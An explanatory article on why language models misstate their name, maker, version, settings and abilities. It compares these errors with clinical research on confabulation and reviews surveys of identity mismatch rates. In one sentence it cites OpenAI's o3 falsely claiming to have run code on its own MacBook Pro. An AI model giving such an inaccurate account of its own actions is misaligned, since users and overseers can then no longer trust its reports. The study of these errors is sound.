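# Why language models make false claims about their own identity and configuration

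## What a model can be asked about itself, and where an answer could come from

A large language model is a program that produces text by predicting, piece by piece, what comes next. Chat assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on these models, and people often ask them who made them, which version they are and what they can do. Many of the answers are false. A well-known example is Kimi K2.5, which the Beijing company Moonshot AI released in January 2026. It could reply to a bare "hi" by introducing itself as Claude, the assistant of the American company Anthropic.

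Moonshot's staff did not dispute this when a user raised it in a question session on Reddit, which VentureBeat covered in *Moonshot’s Kimi K2.5 is 'open,' 595GB, and built for agent swarms* (2026). They said the answer depends largely on the system prompt, which is text that a provider or developer places before the conversation, often including the model's name. By their account, the model would very probably answer "Kimi" with the right system prompt, but an empty one left its answer in an "undefined area", shaped by the text it had learned from. The changelog in Moonshot AI's *Kimi K2.5* (2026), the description that accompanies the downloadable model, shows that the company removed the default system prompt on 29 January because it "might cause confusion to users". After that, anyone who ran the model without writing a system prompt was running it with an empty one, the case in which the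 staff considered its answer undefined. Six months later, RedUSERS reported in the headline of *Kimi ya no se presenta como Claude* (2026) that Kimi no longer introduced itself as Claude.

Any statement a model makes about itself is a *self-report*. A self-report that gives a name or maker other than the official one is an *identity mismatch*.

### How developers build and run a chat model

Developers start with pretraining. They split a very large body of text (books, news, computer code, forum threads) into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and have the model predict each token from the ones before it. After each batch of predictions, an optimisation procedure adjusts the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output, to make the correct tokens slightly more probable. Moonshot made Kimi K2.5 by continuing the pretraining of an earlier model on about 15 trillion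 tokens of text and images.

Pretraining yields a model that can continue almost any document. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) explains how such a model can already serve as a crude assistant. A developer writes the start of a dialogue between a user and an assistant, stops where the assistant's turn begins, and lets the model continue. In an early version of this method, from 2021, researchers placed fourteen sample conversations before the user's request so that a helpful reply became the most likely continuation. Post-training then adjusts the weights further on dialogues of this kind, making helpful and accurate replies more likely and other replies less likely. The format stays the same afterwards. When someone types a question into a chat app, the software inserts it into a transcript and the model writes the assistant's turn. "I'm Claude" is one such continuation,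 and a fairly natural one after somebody has greeted an AI assistant.

The weights stay fixed after training, but the context can change with each request. The context is the text given to the model, which includes the system prompt, the conversation so far, and any documents or results from other programs. The context window is the most text the model can process at once, which is 1 million tokens for Claude Fable 5.2, according to Anthropic's *Release notes* (2026) for developers. The model uses the weights and the context to compute activations, which are temporary numbers that pass through it layer by layer. The final result is a score for every token it could produce next.

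The serving software, which runs the model and passes text in and out, turns those scores into probabilities and draws one token at random. It then adds that token to the context and repeats the whole procedure. A setting called the temperature controls how much chance enters the draw. If token *i* has the score $s_i$ and the temperature is $T$, its probability is

$$p_i = \frac{e^{s_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{s_j/T}}$$

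Suppose that at a temperature of 1 a model begins its answer with "Kimi" 80 percent of the time and with "Claude" 20 percent. At 0.7 the share of "Claude" falls to about 12 percent, at 0.5 it falls to about 6 percent, and at zero the software always picks the top-scoring token, which here is "Kimi". At temperatures above zero, the same model can therefore give different names to two people who ask the same question. A single answer is weak evidence of how a model usually answers, so surveys repeat their questions. In *Who do LLMs self-identify as*, a survey of 190 models published on the forum LessWrong, each model answered every question five times at a temperature of 0.7.

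### Five kinds of question

The correct answer to a question about a model may be in its weights, its context, the software that serves it, or the developer's records. The model generates its answer from only the first two, so a fact stored elsewhere has to be copied into one of them before the model can use it.

| Question about | Where the true answer sits | Can the model reach it? |
|---|---|---|
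| Name and maker | Company records | Yes, if post-training put a copy in the weights or a system prompt puts one in the context |
| Version | Company records; the serving software's record of which model handled the request | Usually only from the context |
| Instructions and settings | Instructions in the context; settings such as temperature in the serving software | Instructions yes; settings only if someone writes them into the context |
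| Abilities | Skills in the weights, with test results in company records; tools in the serving software | Tools if the context lists them; skills partly, by attempting the task |
| Reasons for its actions | The activations that led to the action, and the weights behind them | Disputed; the context holds only the visible text |

**Name and maker.** A company chooses its model's name, and nothing in the model's computations determines it. Anthropic sells one underlying model as two products, Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, which differ in their safeguards. Even someone who could inspect the weights perfectly could not tell which product a customer was using. Developers who want a model to give the right name and maker add sample dialogues to post-training in which a user asks and the assistant answers correctly, or they put the name in the system prompt.

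Serving records, which show who processed a request, can also matter. On 10 September 2026, Anthropic alleged that Moonshot had been passing some Kimi customers' requests to Claude and showing them Claude's answers. *Kimi被指找Claude代答，中國AI自主能力受質疑* (林, 2026) reports that the allegation covers nearly 300,000 requests over ten days, sent through 5,380 accounts that Anthropic considers fraudulent. Moonshot declined to comment. If the allegation is right, "I'm Claude" may have been true when a customer of Kimi's online service read it during those days, and only the serving records could show that. The allegation doesn't apply to people who run Kimi's downloaded weights on their own machines, since they know which model is answering.

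Models are worse at naming their exact version than their family. The experiments in *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* (2025) included four reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer: OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4. The four models gave the correct family name in 314 of 320 trials and the exact model name in none.

Timing explains much of this. Anthropic says Claude Opus 5 has reliable knowledge up to the end of May 2026, and the company's *Release notes* (2026) for its apps date the launch to 24 July, about eight weeks later. Nearly everything the public has written about a model called Claude Opus 5 therefore came too late for the model to learn from. Its training text does contain many older names, so without later correction, a model continuing a sentence that begins "I am based on" has mostly its predecessors and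 their competitors to draw on.

In a post titled *Cheating with model providing?*, a user of OpenAI's developer forum described asking a model whether it was GPT-3.5 or GPT-4 through the API, the channel by which other software calls a model. The serving software labelled the response "gpt-4o-2024-08-06", but the model's text read "I am based on the GPT-3.5 architecture." The user suspected fraud, but the label came from the system that had routed the request, while the model had produced its sentence by prediction. In a later thread, *Gpt5-nano API model keeps telling it's GPT4*, another developer reported the same problem with a newer model, and someone replied that training on world knowledge happens well before a company assigns the model's name. The person who replied does not appear to work for OpenAI, but the dates for Claude Opus 5 fit this explanation well.

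AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks by operating other software, also give outdated model names when they fill in forms. *Say Shibboleth* (2026) used traps that asked visiting agents for a model name, and collected 16,925 names from 15 models. Six of the ten most common wrong names belonged to models that no provider still serves. This is indirect evidence about self-reports, because an agent may enter a name because the server is likely to accept it, but it does show which names agents produce most readily.

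A model cannot look up its own version. An older answer on Microsoft's question-and-answer site compares asking a model for its version to asking it for today's weather, because the reply can be right only by chance. The same answer directs customers to the list of deployments in their account, which shows the model in use. Developers can also supply the version in the context. Kuware's *Claude prompting best practices* (2026), a copy of Anthropic's guidance, gives a sample line: "The current model is Claude Opus 4.6." Anthropic does the same in its own apps. The system prompt in Anthropic's *Prompt sistem Claude Opus 5* (2026) names the selected version near the top. It also explains that users can switch models during a conversation, so an earlier message with a different name may have been correct when the model produced it, and that a user who selected Claude Fable may get a reply from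 Opus 5 because safeguards redirect some queries. Anthropic's *System prompts* page adds that updates to these app prompts do not apply to the API. Developers who call Claude through the API have to write their own line.

**Instructions and settings.** Instructions and settings look alike to a user, but only instructions are necessarily text in the model's context. The model can process them and, in principle, repeat them, though it may not do so. Anthropic's system prompt for an earlier model (*Системные подсказки Claude Opus 4.8*, 2026) directs it not to attribute its behaviour to the prompt, on the ground that users cannot see the prompt and find such remarks confusing. Temperature is a setting, a number in the serving software that affects which token the model produces but is not part of the input text. A model that states its temperature is guessing, unless someone has written the figure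 into the context. The current date also has to be supplied in the context, and Anthropic's prompt for Opus 5 has a blank where software inserts it.

Users often cannot see the instructions either. Companies that host other developers' models sometimes add a system prompt, which may supply a name or hide one. The LessWrong survey screened for this by sending very short messages such as "hi" and counting the tokens the host registered. A count above about ten meant the host had added text. Of 238 models on OpenRouter, a marketplace for model access, 180 had at least one host that passed this check. For the others, a correct name might have come only from the host's prompt.

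**Abilities.** A model's abilities depend partly on its weights, since training determines whether it can translate Finnish or multiply large numbers. The weights contain no list of these skills, so developers find out by testing and publish some of the results, as Anthropic (2026) does in the model reports on its Transparency Hub. Abilities also depend on what the serving software connects to the model, such as web search, a calendar, or a place to run code. A list of tools in the context helps, but it may be incomplete. Anthropic warned Opus 4.8 in its system prompt that the visible list was partial, and directed it to search for further tools before telling a user that something was unavailable. Models can also claim abilities they lack. Marks and colleagues cite a case in which OpenAI's o3 claimed to have run code on its own MacBook Pro.

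**Reasons for its actions.** When a user asks why a model chose one word over another, the true answer lies in the activations that produced the choice. The model can construct a plausible explanation from the words in its context, including any reasoning it wrote out beforehand, much as an outside reader could. Experiments are needed to determine whether it can also draw on the activations themselves. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, a study of Claude models, makes a distinction that is needed for such experiments. A self-report is *accurate* if it is true, whatever produced it. It is *grounded* if the state it describes caused it, so that a different state would have led to a different report. The paper gives the example of a model that correctly calls itself a transformer, the standard design for language models, because its developers trained it to do so. This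 report is accurate, but the model did not inspect itself to produce it. The same is true of nearly every correct answer a model gives about its name.

### What counts as confabulation

Doctors first described confabulation in patients with brain damage. Here it means a false statement made without intent to deceive by a speaker who does not notice that it is false. A liar knows the true answer and means to hide it. An ordinary factual error is also made in good faith, but it typically passes on a faulty source, as when someone reads out a departure time from last year's timetable. A confabulating speaker lacks the right record, or has the wrong one, and answers as fluently as if remembering. For a language model, "does not notice" refers only to behaviour, meaning that the model gives the answer without correcting it or showing any doubt.

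Some identity mismatches fall outside the definition. A shop may instruct its assistant to call itself Aria, and a model that does so is following the system prompt. If Moonshot did relay requests to Claude, the name "Claude" in those replies was true. Kimi K2.5 calling itself Claude while running from its own weights with an empty system prompt fits the definition better, since the name is false and nobody told the model to give it. It is harder to tell from outside whether the weights also held the right name. If they did, the model selected the wrong answer rather than lacking the right one.

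## What research on patients found about confabulation

Clinicians face the same uncertainty when a patient gives a false answer. The patient may lack the right memory, or may have it but recall a different one. Over more than a century, clinicians have proposed half a dozen explanations, and since the 1990s they have tested several of them directly. Those tests don't show whether any of the explanations fits a language model.

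### The patients and their stories

The Russian psychiatrist Sergei Korsakoff described confabulation around 1890 in people with severe memory loss, many of them malnourished heavy drinkers. Doctors now report it most often after head injuries, encephalitis (inflammation of the brain) and ruptured aneurysms of an artery near the base of the frontal lobes. Schnider (2013), in *Orbitofrontal Reality Filtering*, describes a retired psychiatrist who was a patient in his hospital after such a rupture. She was convinced that she worked there and repeatedly left her therapy sessions because she thought she had patients to see. A young lawyer with encephalitis searched desperately for her files, certain that she was due in court. Both women kept these beliefs even though they could see that they were in a hospital.

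*Observations on the Clinical Features of the Wernicke–Korsakoff Syndrome* (Kopelman, 2023) describes a man of 61 who drank a bottle of whisky a day. In the early 2000s he gave the year as 1976 and his age as 42. After about ten weeks in hospital, he thought he had been there for two days. He said his brother had emigrated, although the brother visited him every week. He also said he had recently married a local girl in Lancaster, but the marriage had taken place long before.

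Most of the false content in confabulations comes from the patient's real past, especially from habits. Dalla Barba and La Corte (2015), in *A neurophenomenological model for the role of the hippocampus in temporal consciousness*, report that less than 5 percent of the confabulations their group recorded were bizarre or fantastic. The rest were plausible enough to fool a stranger. One patient waiting for a brain scan told the radiologist that he had come to the hospital with a sick friend, and that the friend's neurologist had noticed he had problems too and sent him for the scan. The radiologist suspected nothing, although the friend did not exist.

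Challenging a patient's confabulation can produce another. *Stranger than Fiction*, a paper on confabulation in everyday life, describes Henry, who had frontal brain damage. He correctly said he was married with four children, but said he had been married for four months instead of 30 years. When asked how he could have four children after four months, he falsely replied that they were adopted. Researchers call the first error primary confabulation and the second, which defends it, secondary confabulation.

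### From two types to four

Early clinicians classified confabulations by how they arose and how strange they were. *Substance abuse and susceptibility to false memory formation* recounts that in 1901 the German psychiatrist Karl Bonhoeffer distinguished dream-like inventions from "confabulations of embarrassment", also called momentary confabulations, which patients use to cover a gap in memory. In 1972, Berlyne made a similar distinction between fantastic and momentary confabulations, and defined the momentary kind as a response to questioning made of true memories displaced in time. In 1987, Kopelman proposed the terms most researchers use today, "provoked" for confabulation that answers a direct question and "spontaneous" for confabulation that arises without one.

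This left open whether spontaneous confabulation was a separate disorder or just a severe case of the provoked kind. Schnider, von Daniken and Gutbrod (1996), in *The mechanisms of spontaneous and provoked confabulations*, tried to settle the question with 16 patients who had severe amnesia. An examiner can never be sure that a remark was unprompted, so they classed patients as spontaneous confabulators only if they had acted on a false belief. For example, a patient who talked of addressing parliament did not qualify until he packed a suitcase for the trip. They measured provoked confabulation by counting the false words patients added when recalling a list they had learned.

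Patients could score high on either measure and low on the other. A woman of 58 added no false words, yet she packed her suitcase one morning and said goodbye to a nurse because she believed her little boy needed feeding, though her children were adults. Another woman added 37 false words, but she knew where she was, never confabulated in conversation and never acted on a false belief. If one disorder were a stronger form of the other, the first woman should have added many false words too.

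Schnider later divided confabulations into four forms, and *Forms of confabulation* (Nahum, Bouzerda-Wahlen and colleagues, 2012) compared them in 29 amnesic patients. Kopelman's term "provoked" had come to cover two of these forms, false words in a memory test and false answers in conversation. The number of false words a patient produced in the test did not predict the number of false answers they gave in conversation.

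| Form | What the patient does | What Nahum and colleagues found it went with |
|---|---|---|
| Intrusions | Adds false items when recalling a list | None of the abilities tested |
| Momentary confabulation | Gives false answers in conversation or to questions | Slow switching between tasks, answering questions about things that do not exist, and one of two tests of reality filtering |
| Behaviourally spontaneous confabulation | Acts on false beliefs and is confused about time, place or situation | Failure on both tests of reality filtering |
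| Fantastic confabulation | Tells impossible stories | Severe impairment across most tests, in the one patient studied |

The patient with fantastic confabulation was a 34-year-old man who said that soldiers had landed a helicopter in his garden to kill him because he was a spy. The forms of confabulation can overlap, since people who act on false beliefs usually also talk about them.

### Do patients fill gaps to avoid embarrassment?

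Bonhoeffer's explanation has lasted. The fourth edition of the American Psychiatric Association's diagnostic manual described confabulation as reciting imaginary events to fill gaps in memory, and an archived entry in StatPearls, an online medical reference, also presents it as a way to fill gaps. The idea is intuitive. If it is right, people who invent answers to hide their ignorance should do so whatever the question is about.

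In 1996, Schnider and his co-workers tested whether confabulation comes from a general urge to fill gaps in memory. They asked 30 questions, half about real things, such as "Who is Prince Charles?", and half about things they had made up, such as "Who is Princess Lolita?" and "What is a water-cove?" Nobody can remember Princess Lolita, so every patient had a gap there. On average, the twelve healthy people answered 0.8 of the 15 fake questions, the spontaneous confabulators 3.2, and the other amnesic patients 1.1. The differences between the groups were not significant, but only five spontaneous confabulators took the test, so a real difference could have been missed. Two of the five answered more fake questions than any healthy person did. Two others answered none, although they were acting on false beliefs at the time, and it is hard to see how a general urge to fill gaps could explain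 their cases.

Dalla Barba asked questions that have an answer almost nobody could give, such as what the person did on 13 March 1985. Healthy people reply that they don't know. Dalla Barba and La Corte say that confabulating patients generally do the same, and they consider the gap-filling account refuted. In the study of 29 patients, Nahum and colleagues found so few false answers to such questions that they did not analyse them separately.

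There are exceptions. The man who thought it was 1976 had a raised score on unanswerable questions about his own life, and so did an earlier patient whom Kopelman and his colleagues had tested. Nahum's team also found that patients who answered more fake questions gave more false answers in general, with a correlation of 0.69. Only five of the 25 patients who took the fake-question test answered any fake questions, so this correlation depends heavily on those five. Nahum's team still concluded that a tendency to fill gaps contributes to some momentary confabulations.

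Even then, embarrassment isn't necessarily the reason. The psychiatrist Arnold Pick suggested in 1921 that the brain fills gaps in memory automatically, much as it fills in the blind spot in vision.

The "I don't know" answers also narrow down the other explanations. They show that these patients can still notice that they have no answer, at least when nothing comes to mind, as with a question about an invented princess. A question about yesterday can bring up memories of thousands of ordinary working days, and a patient who accepts one of those days as yesterday won't notice a gap.

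### Poor control, poor checking, lost time or wishful thinking

Many confabulating patients have damage to the frontal lobes, which support executive functions such as planning, switching between tasks and holding back unsuitable responses. In one standard test of these functions, people connect numbers in order, then alternate between numbers and letters. In Nahum's study, the extra time patients needed for the alternating version accounted for 70 percent of the variation in their momentary confabulations.

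That link is strong, but it does not extend to patients who act on their false beliefs. Executive tests generally did not distinguish these patients from others with equally severe amnesia. Dalla Barba and La Corte cite patients who confabulate without executive problems, and others who have executive problems but do not confabulate.

**Monitoring.** According to several theories, everyone retrieves wrong memories, but healthy people catch them. Burgess and Shallice (1996) proposed that a person specifies what to look for in memory and then checks what comes back. Moscovitch calls the effortful version of this search strategic retrieval. When it fails, the person accepts the first idea that comes to mind as a memory. Gilboa, Moscovitch and others found support for this by asking patients to retell fairy tales and Bible stories. Confabulating patients added more wrong details, even though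 the stories had nothing to do with their own lives.

Johnson and Raye concentrated on source monitoring, which is working out where a memory came from, such as whether one did something or only imagined it. This theory did worse in a direct test. Johnson and two colleagues compared a confabulating patient with other patients who had frontal damage but did not confabulate, and all were equally poor at judging sources. *False Memory in Alzheimer's Disease* (El Haj, Colombel and colleagues, 2020) reviews experiments in which Alzheimer's patients imagined a simple action, such as folding a sheet of paper, and later remembered having done it. Yet in the one study it cites on spontaneous confabulation in the disease, staff saw it only occasionally. Confusion about sources may contribute to confabulation, but it seems too common to be the whole cause.

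Dalla Barba objects, more philosophically, that if some part of the frontal lobe inspects memories and passes only the true ones, that part must already be able to tell which are true. The theory would then leave unexplained how the brain tells true memories from false ones. This objection has less force against a theory like Schnider's, which identifies a signal the check could use, than against one that includes only the claim that checking occurs.

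Dalla Barba's theory starts from the observation that patients confabulate about their past, present and plans, but often answer questions about public events correctly. He and La Corte propose that these patients still have a sense of personal time but apply it to the wrong material. On this account, when patients are asked about yesterday, they cannot recall the particular day, so they take a routine ("I went to work") and experience it as a single event.

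This fits well with an experiment by their group in which participants studied some items once and others four times. Confabulating patients, unlike other amnesic patients, judged that they had seen the repeated items only once.

Researchers disagree about the anatomical part of the theory. Dalla Barba and La Corte argue that patients can confabulate only if at least part of the hippocampus, a structure essential for forming new memories, still works. People who have completely lost the hippocampus on both sides of the brain have amnesia but, they say, do not confabulate. Schnider replies that extensive damage to the hippocampus does not prevent confabulation. They also interpret the lawyer's case differently, because her inflammation was severe in the left hippocampus but mild in the right.

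**Motivated recall.** Fotopoulou and colleagues noticed that confabulations often describe a patient's situation as more pleasant than it is, and proposed that wishes bias what patients recall. But confabulations are not always pleasant. One man in Nahum's study believed he had to arrange the funeral of his wife and daughter, who both visited him regularly.

Liverani, Manuel and colleagues (2016), in *No Influence of Positive Emotion on Orbitofrontal Reality Filtering*, tested whether pleasant material affects reality filtering in 19 healthy volunteers, using Schnider's picture task while recording electrical activity from the scalp. The brain response that the group associates with reality filtering was the same for pleasant and neutral pictures, which shows that pleasant material does not disturb the filter in healthy people. The study did not test whether wishes affect which false memory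 a patient produces once the filter has failed, and Schnider allows that motives may shape the content.

### Schnider's picture task and reality filtering

Schnider asked why some patients are confused about their present situation while others with equally bad memories are not. His 1996 study introduced a task that distinguished the two groups.

1. The patient watches a series of 120 line drawings on a screen, each for two seconds. Eight of the drawings appear six times, and the others appear once. For each drawing, the patient says whether it has already appeared in this series.
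2. In this first run a feeling of familiarity is enough. If a drawing looks familiar, it must be a repeat. Many amnesic patients do reasonably well, and the spontaneous confabulators did no worse than the others.
3. An hour later the patient sees the same drawings again, but different ones repeat. The examiner tells the patient to forget the first run and to say "yes" only to drawings that have already appeared in the second.
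4. Now every drawing may look familiar, so familiarity no longer gives the answer. The patient has to separate "I have seen this" from "I have seen this in the current run".

Spontaneous confabulators go wrong at the fourth step. They say "yes" to drawings that are appearing for the first time in the second run. To allow for differences in general memory, the researchers divide each run's false alarms, $F$, by its correct recognitions, $H$, and calculate the increase:

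$$\text{confusion score} = \frac{F_2}{H_2} - \frac{F_1}{H_1}$$

If a patient correctly recognises 30 repeats in each run, with 3 false alarms in the first and 18 in the second, the score is 18/30 − 3/30 = 0.5. A patient with a much weaker memory might recognise only 15 repeats and make 3 false alarms in each run, which gives a score of zero. In the 1996 study, every spontaneous confabulator tested scored higher than every other amnesic patient and every healthy participant. The Geneva group later used 0.3 as the cutoff.

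Schnider explains this kind of confabulation as a failure of *reality filtering*, an early brain process that marks memories that don't belong to the present situation. Without that mark, any memory that comes up feels as if it concerns the present. The retired psychiatrist had seen patients for much of her life. On this account, she thought of a waiting patient as anyone retired from that work might, but her brain didn't mark the thought as out of date.

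Several kinds of evidence support this account. These patients' lesions overlap most in the posterior medial orbitofrontal cortex, on the underside of the frontal lobes, and healthy people activate the same area during the second run. Healthy people's scalp recordings also differ for the critical drawings after 200 to 300 milliseconds. Signs of recognising a picture appear only at 400 to 600 milliseconds, so the filter seems to act before a person knows what the memory is. As patients recovered, their scores on the task returned to normal along with their sense of where they were.

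Schnider links the filter to extinction, the ability to give up an expectation once it stops coming true. The psychiatrist, for example, kept looking for her patients even though she never found them. To test this, his group showed people two faces and asked them to predict which one would have a black disk on its nose. The disk stayed with one face for several turns and then switched. After a turn on which the disk failed to appear, the behaviourally spontaneous confabulators in Nahum and colleagues' study stayed with the old face 74 percent of the time, against 24 percent for the other amnesic patients. The two groups also differed in learning the original rule, though much less than in giving it up. In an earlier study with a similar test, Schnider reports, the two kinds of patients had learned the rule about equally well. In Nahum and colleagues' study, the rate of staying with the old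 face, combined with a test of delayed recall, classified 93 percent of the patients correctly.

Most of this evidence comes from small studies by Schnider's own group. The task seems to predict much less when researchers select patients by disease rather than matching them for the severity of their amnesia. Most people with damage in the critical area never develop lasting confusion, and most who develop it later recover, for reasons nobody has explained. Dalla Barba and La Corte doubt that a brain could verify a memory such as last night's dinner in a third of a second. They also question whether a task that lasts minutes can explain confusion about events from years ago.

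Reality filtering is the best-supported explanation for people who act on false beliefs, but Schnider does not offer it as a general theory of confabulation. Only a fairly small share of patients who give false answers in conversation fail his task, and these momentary confabulations probably have several causes.

### A treatment that reduced confabulation

In *Effectiveness of a neuropsychological treatment for confabulations after brain injury*, Triviño, Ródenas and colleagues (2017) tested a short treatment on 20 patients in Granada who had confabulated for at least three months and acted on their false beliefs. Ten received nine sessions over three weeks, while the other ten were on a waiting list. If confabulating patients had simply lost the ability to check their memories, a few weeks of practice should not restore it.

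In each session the patient studied twelve items, such as words, news stories or family photographs, and recalled them immediately and again after ten minutes. The therapist then went through every error and showed the original item again, so the patient could not dispute the error. The patient was also told that "not answering is better than guessing". Relatives who contradict a confabulating person can rarely offer such proof, and the person can often explain their objections away.

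| Average score | Treated: before | Treated: after | Waiting: before | Waiting: after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confabulations | 30.0 | 8.1 | 29.9 | 35.5 |
| Correct answers | 22.0 | 42.6 | 20.9 | 22.0 |
| No answer | 26.3 | 22.3 | 29.5 | 19.2 |

Treated patients gave about as many answers as before, but far more of them were right. Untreated patients answered more often after three weeks, and nearly all the additional answers were false. Five people from the waiting list later had the treatment, and their average fell to 11.0. Families and therapists reported that nine of the ten patients in the first group had stopped acting on false beliefs.

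The trial was small, and the researchers did not assign patients at random. At first they alternated patients between the two groups. Later they assigned them by home address, placing people from the city on the waiting list and people from elsewhere in the treatment group. Patients on the waiting list had no comparable sessions with a therapist, so attention alone may explain part of the treatment group's improvement. Only five people had a later follow-up.

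The patients improved quickly without regaining a normal memory, since they still did poorly on standard tests of learning and recall. Triviño and colleagues suggest that the patients' ability to check was largely intact but that nothing triggered it, because a single strong memory came to mind with no competing memory. The team did not use Schnider's picture task, so the trial cannot show whether the early filter recovered or deliberate checking made up for it.

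### False explanations without memory loss

People with good memories also give false accounts of themselves, especially when asked why they did something. The clearest demonstrations are experiments in which the experimenter arranged the real cause and therefore knows it.

**Split-brain patients.** Surgeons have treated severe epilepsy by cutting the corpus callosum, the main bundle of fibres between the two halves of the brain. Afterwards, a picture flashed on the far left reaches only the right hemisphere, and one on the far right reaches only the left, which controls speech in most people. In the 1970s, Michael Gazzaniga and Joseph LeDoux showed a patient known as P.S. a chicken's claw on the right and a snowy scene on the left, and asked him to point to related pictures. He pointed to a chicken with his right hand and a shovel with his left.

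The shovel went with the snow, but the image of the snow had not reached the hemisphere that controlled P.S.'s speech. When the researchers asked about his choices, he said that the claw went with the chicken and that you need a shovel to clean out the chicken shed. He stated this as fact, with no sign of guessing. Gazzaniga concluded that the left hemisphere contains an "interpreter", a process that fits an explanation to whatever the person has just done. Few people have had this operation, and fewer have been tested this way, but the result is hard to explain as a failure of memory because the information P.S. needed had never been available to the part of his brain that produced the answer.

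**Denial of paralysis.** After a stroke in the right hemisphere, some people cannot move their left arm but insist that they can. The neurologist Joseph Babinski named this condition anosognosia in 1914. When asked to raise the arm, a patient may say that it has just gone up, or that it is tired today.

In 2008, Fotopoulou and colleagues investigated why some paralysed patients deny their paralysis. They studied four patients who did and four who did not, placing a lifelike rubber hand where each patient would expect to see the left hand. Sometimes they asked the patient to raise it, and sometimes they said that an experimenter would do so. The patients with denial were more likely than the others to report that a motionless hand had moved, mainly when they had intended to move it themselves. The study is small, but it suggests that the false reports came from the patients' intention to move,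 which overrode what they could see, rather than from a general wish to be well.

Healthy people also give mistaken reasons for their choices. In 1977 Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described a study in which they laid out four identical pairs of nylon stockings in a shop and asked passers-by which was the best. From left to right, the pairs were chosen by 12, 17, 31 and 40 percent of people, so position had a large effect. *A Causal Theory of Mnemonic Confabulation* recounts that people explained their choice by the knit, sheerness or elasticity, and denied that position had influenced them.

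Nisbett and Wilson argued that people often have no access to the causes of their judgments and explain them using common beliefs about what counts as a sensible reason. Nisbett and Nancy Bellows tested this the same year. They had students read about a job applicant, rate her, and say how much each fact about her had affected their ratings. Other students, who never read the file, guessed how much such facts would matter. Both groups gave nearly the same answers, and for most of the ratings those answers did not match the effects the researchers had measured. The students who rated the applicant seemed to know no more about what caused their judgments than the outsiders did.

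Critics replied that it is odd to expect someone to give "it was on the right" as a reason. A person may accurately report what she noticed about the stockings and still miss what decided her choice. Anders Ericsson and Herbert Simon argued in 1980 that people are more reliable when they report their thoughts during a task than when they explain their actions afterwards.

**Choice blindness.** Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues removed much of this ambiguity in 2005 by asking people to explain choices they had not made. They showed 120 participants 15 pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face was more attractive. The experimenter then handed over the chosen photograph and asked why the participant had chosen it. On three of the 15 trials, the experimenter used a card trick to hand over the rejected photograph instead.

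Participants noticed about 13 percent of these swaps at the time. Even when the researchers counted every later sign of suspicion, the figure rose to only about a quarter. Most people went on to justify choosing the face in front of them. One man said that he liked earrings, although the woman he had actually picked wore none. The explanations for swapped faces were about as detailed, emotional and confident as those for real choices, so a listener could not have told them apart by tone.

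Claire Petitmengin and colleagues repeated the experiment in 2013, but before some of the explanations, a trained interviewer helped the participant recall and describe the moment of choosing step by step. People who had this help detected the swap in 80 percent of cases. Participants remembered enough of their original choice to notice the swap, but most did not use that memory when someone simply asked them why they had made it.

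## How often models give the wrong name or maker

A wrong name or maker is the easiest false self-report to count, because the official answer is public. An early study, *I'm Spartacus, No, I'm Spartacus* (2024), called the problem "model identity confusion" and reported it in 7 of 27 models. Much larger surveys in 2026 produced error rates of less than 1 percent, 8 percent and 82 percent. Much of that spread comes from how the researchers asked and what they counted.

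### Two surveys on LessWrong

*Some models don't identify with their official name*, a LessWrong post from March 2026, tested 102 models with 32 short prompts. The prompts included "What is your name?", "Introduce yourself", Chinese versions of such questions, and bare greetings like "hi". Some prompts were repeated, so each model received 56 requests, all without a system prompt. A program then searched the answers, and any reasoning the model had written out first, for the names of other models and companies.

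The results section lists 38 models that identified as a different model at least once and 64 that never did. The introduction gives the first figure as 36, but only 38 fits a total of 102. DeepSeek V3.2 Speciale had the highest rate (77 percent), followed by Kimi K2.5 (39 percent), Step 3.5 Flash (27 percent), Mercury 2 (23 percent) and DeepSeek V3 (16 percent).

One prompt asked "Are you" followed by the model's official name, which gave away the right answer and so tends to lower these rates. Searching the reasoning text can raise them by adding mismatches that a user would never see. For example, DeepSeek V3.2 Speciale wrote "As ChatGPT, I should respond" in its reasoning, and the search could count that line even if the visible reply contained no name.

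The same author's later survey of 190 models was more uniform, with every model answering eight questions in eight languages, five times each, for 320 answers per model. GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, read each answer and extracted the name or maker. The author counted a mismatch whenever the name differed from the model's official family name. About 60 percent of the models gave a wrong name at least once, but wrong names made up only about 8 percent of all answers, and the median model gave a wrong name in less than 1 percent of its answers.

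### How a rare error reaches most models

These figures are compatible because 320 answers give even a rare error many chances to appear. If a model gives a wrong name with probability $p$ each time, and its answers are independent of each other, the chance of at least one wrong name in $n$ answers is

$$P(\text{at least one}) = 1 - (1-p)^n$$

A model that gets its name wrong 0.3 percent of the time has about a 62 percent chance of doing so at least once in 320 answers. The survey would therefore probably list it among the models that get their name wrong, even though someone who asked it once a day would wait about eleven months, on average, for a wrong answer.

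| Wrong names per answer | Chance of at least one in 56 answers | Chance of at least one in 320 answers |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 5% | 27% |
| 0.3% | 15% | 62% |
| 1% | 43% | 96% |
| 5% | 94% | almost 100% |

The share of models with a mismatch was 37 percent in the March survey and about 60 percent in the later one. This difference is not evidence that models got worse, because the later survey asked each model nearly six times as many questions, in more languages.

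The formula doesn't account for differences in error rate between questions and languages, but this makes little difference here. If a model made all its mistakes in Japanese, where it gave 40 answers, an overall error rate of 0.3 percent would mean 2.4 percent in Japanese, and the chance of at least one wrong name would still be about 62 percent.

The same arithmetic applies to the judge's mistakes. If GPT-4o mini misread three answers in a thousand as wrong names, a model that always named itself correctly would have a 62 percent chance of being counted as one that sometimes got its name wrong. Those misreadings would affect the pooled rate of 8 percent much less, adding only about 0.3 percentage points.

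The pooled rate has a different weakness because it depends heavily on a few models. Each model gave the same number of answers, so 8 percent is also the average across models. If half the models stayed below 1 percent, the other half must have averaged about 15 percent or more.

A newer dataset, *Data Explorer*, also shows errors concentrated in a few models. It comes from ZenMux, a service that sells access to many companies' models, and covers 48 models asked who they are in ten languages. Of 50,700 answers, 8.2 percent named the wrong company. Three models (DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, Tencent's Hy3 preview and Meituan's LongCat 2.5 preview) gave more than half of those wrong answers, and without them the rate would be about 4 percent. The close match between the overall rate and the LessWrong figure is therefore probably a coincidence.

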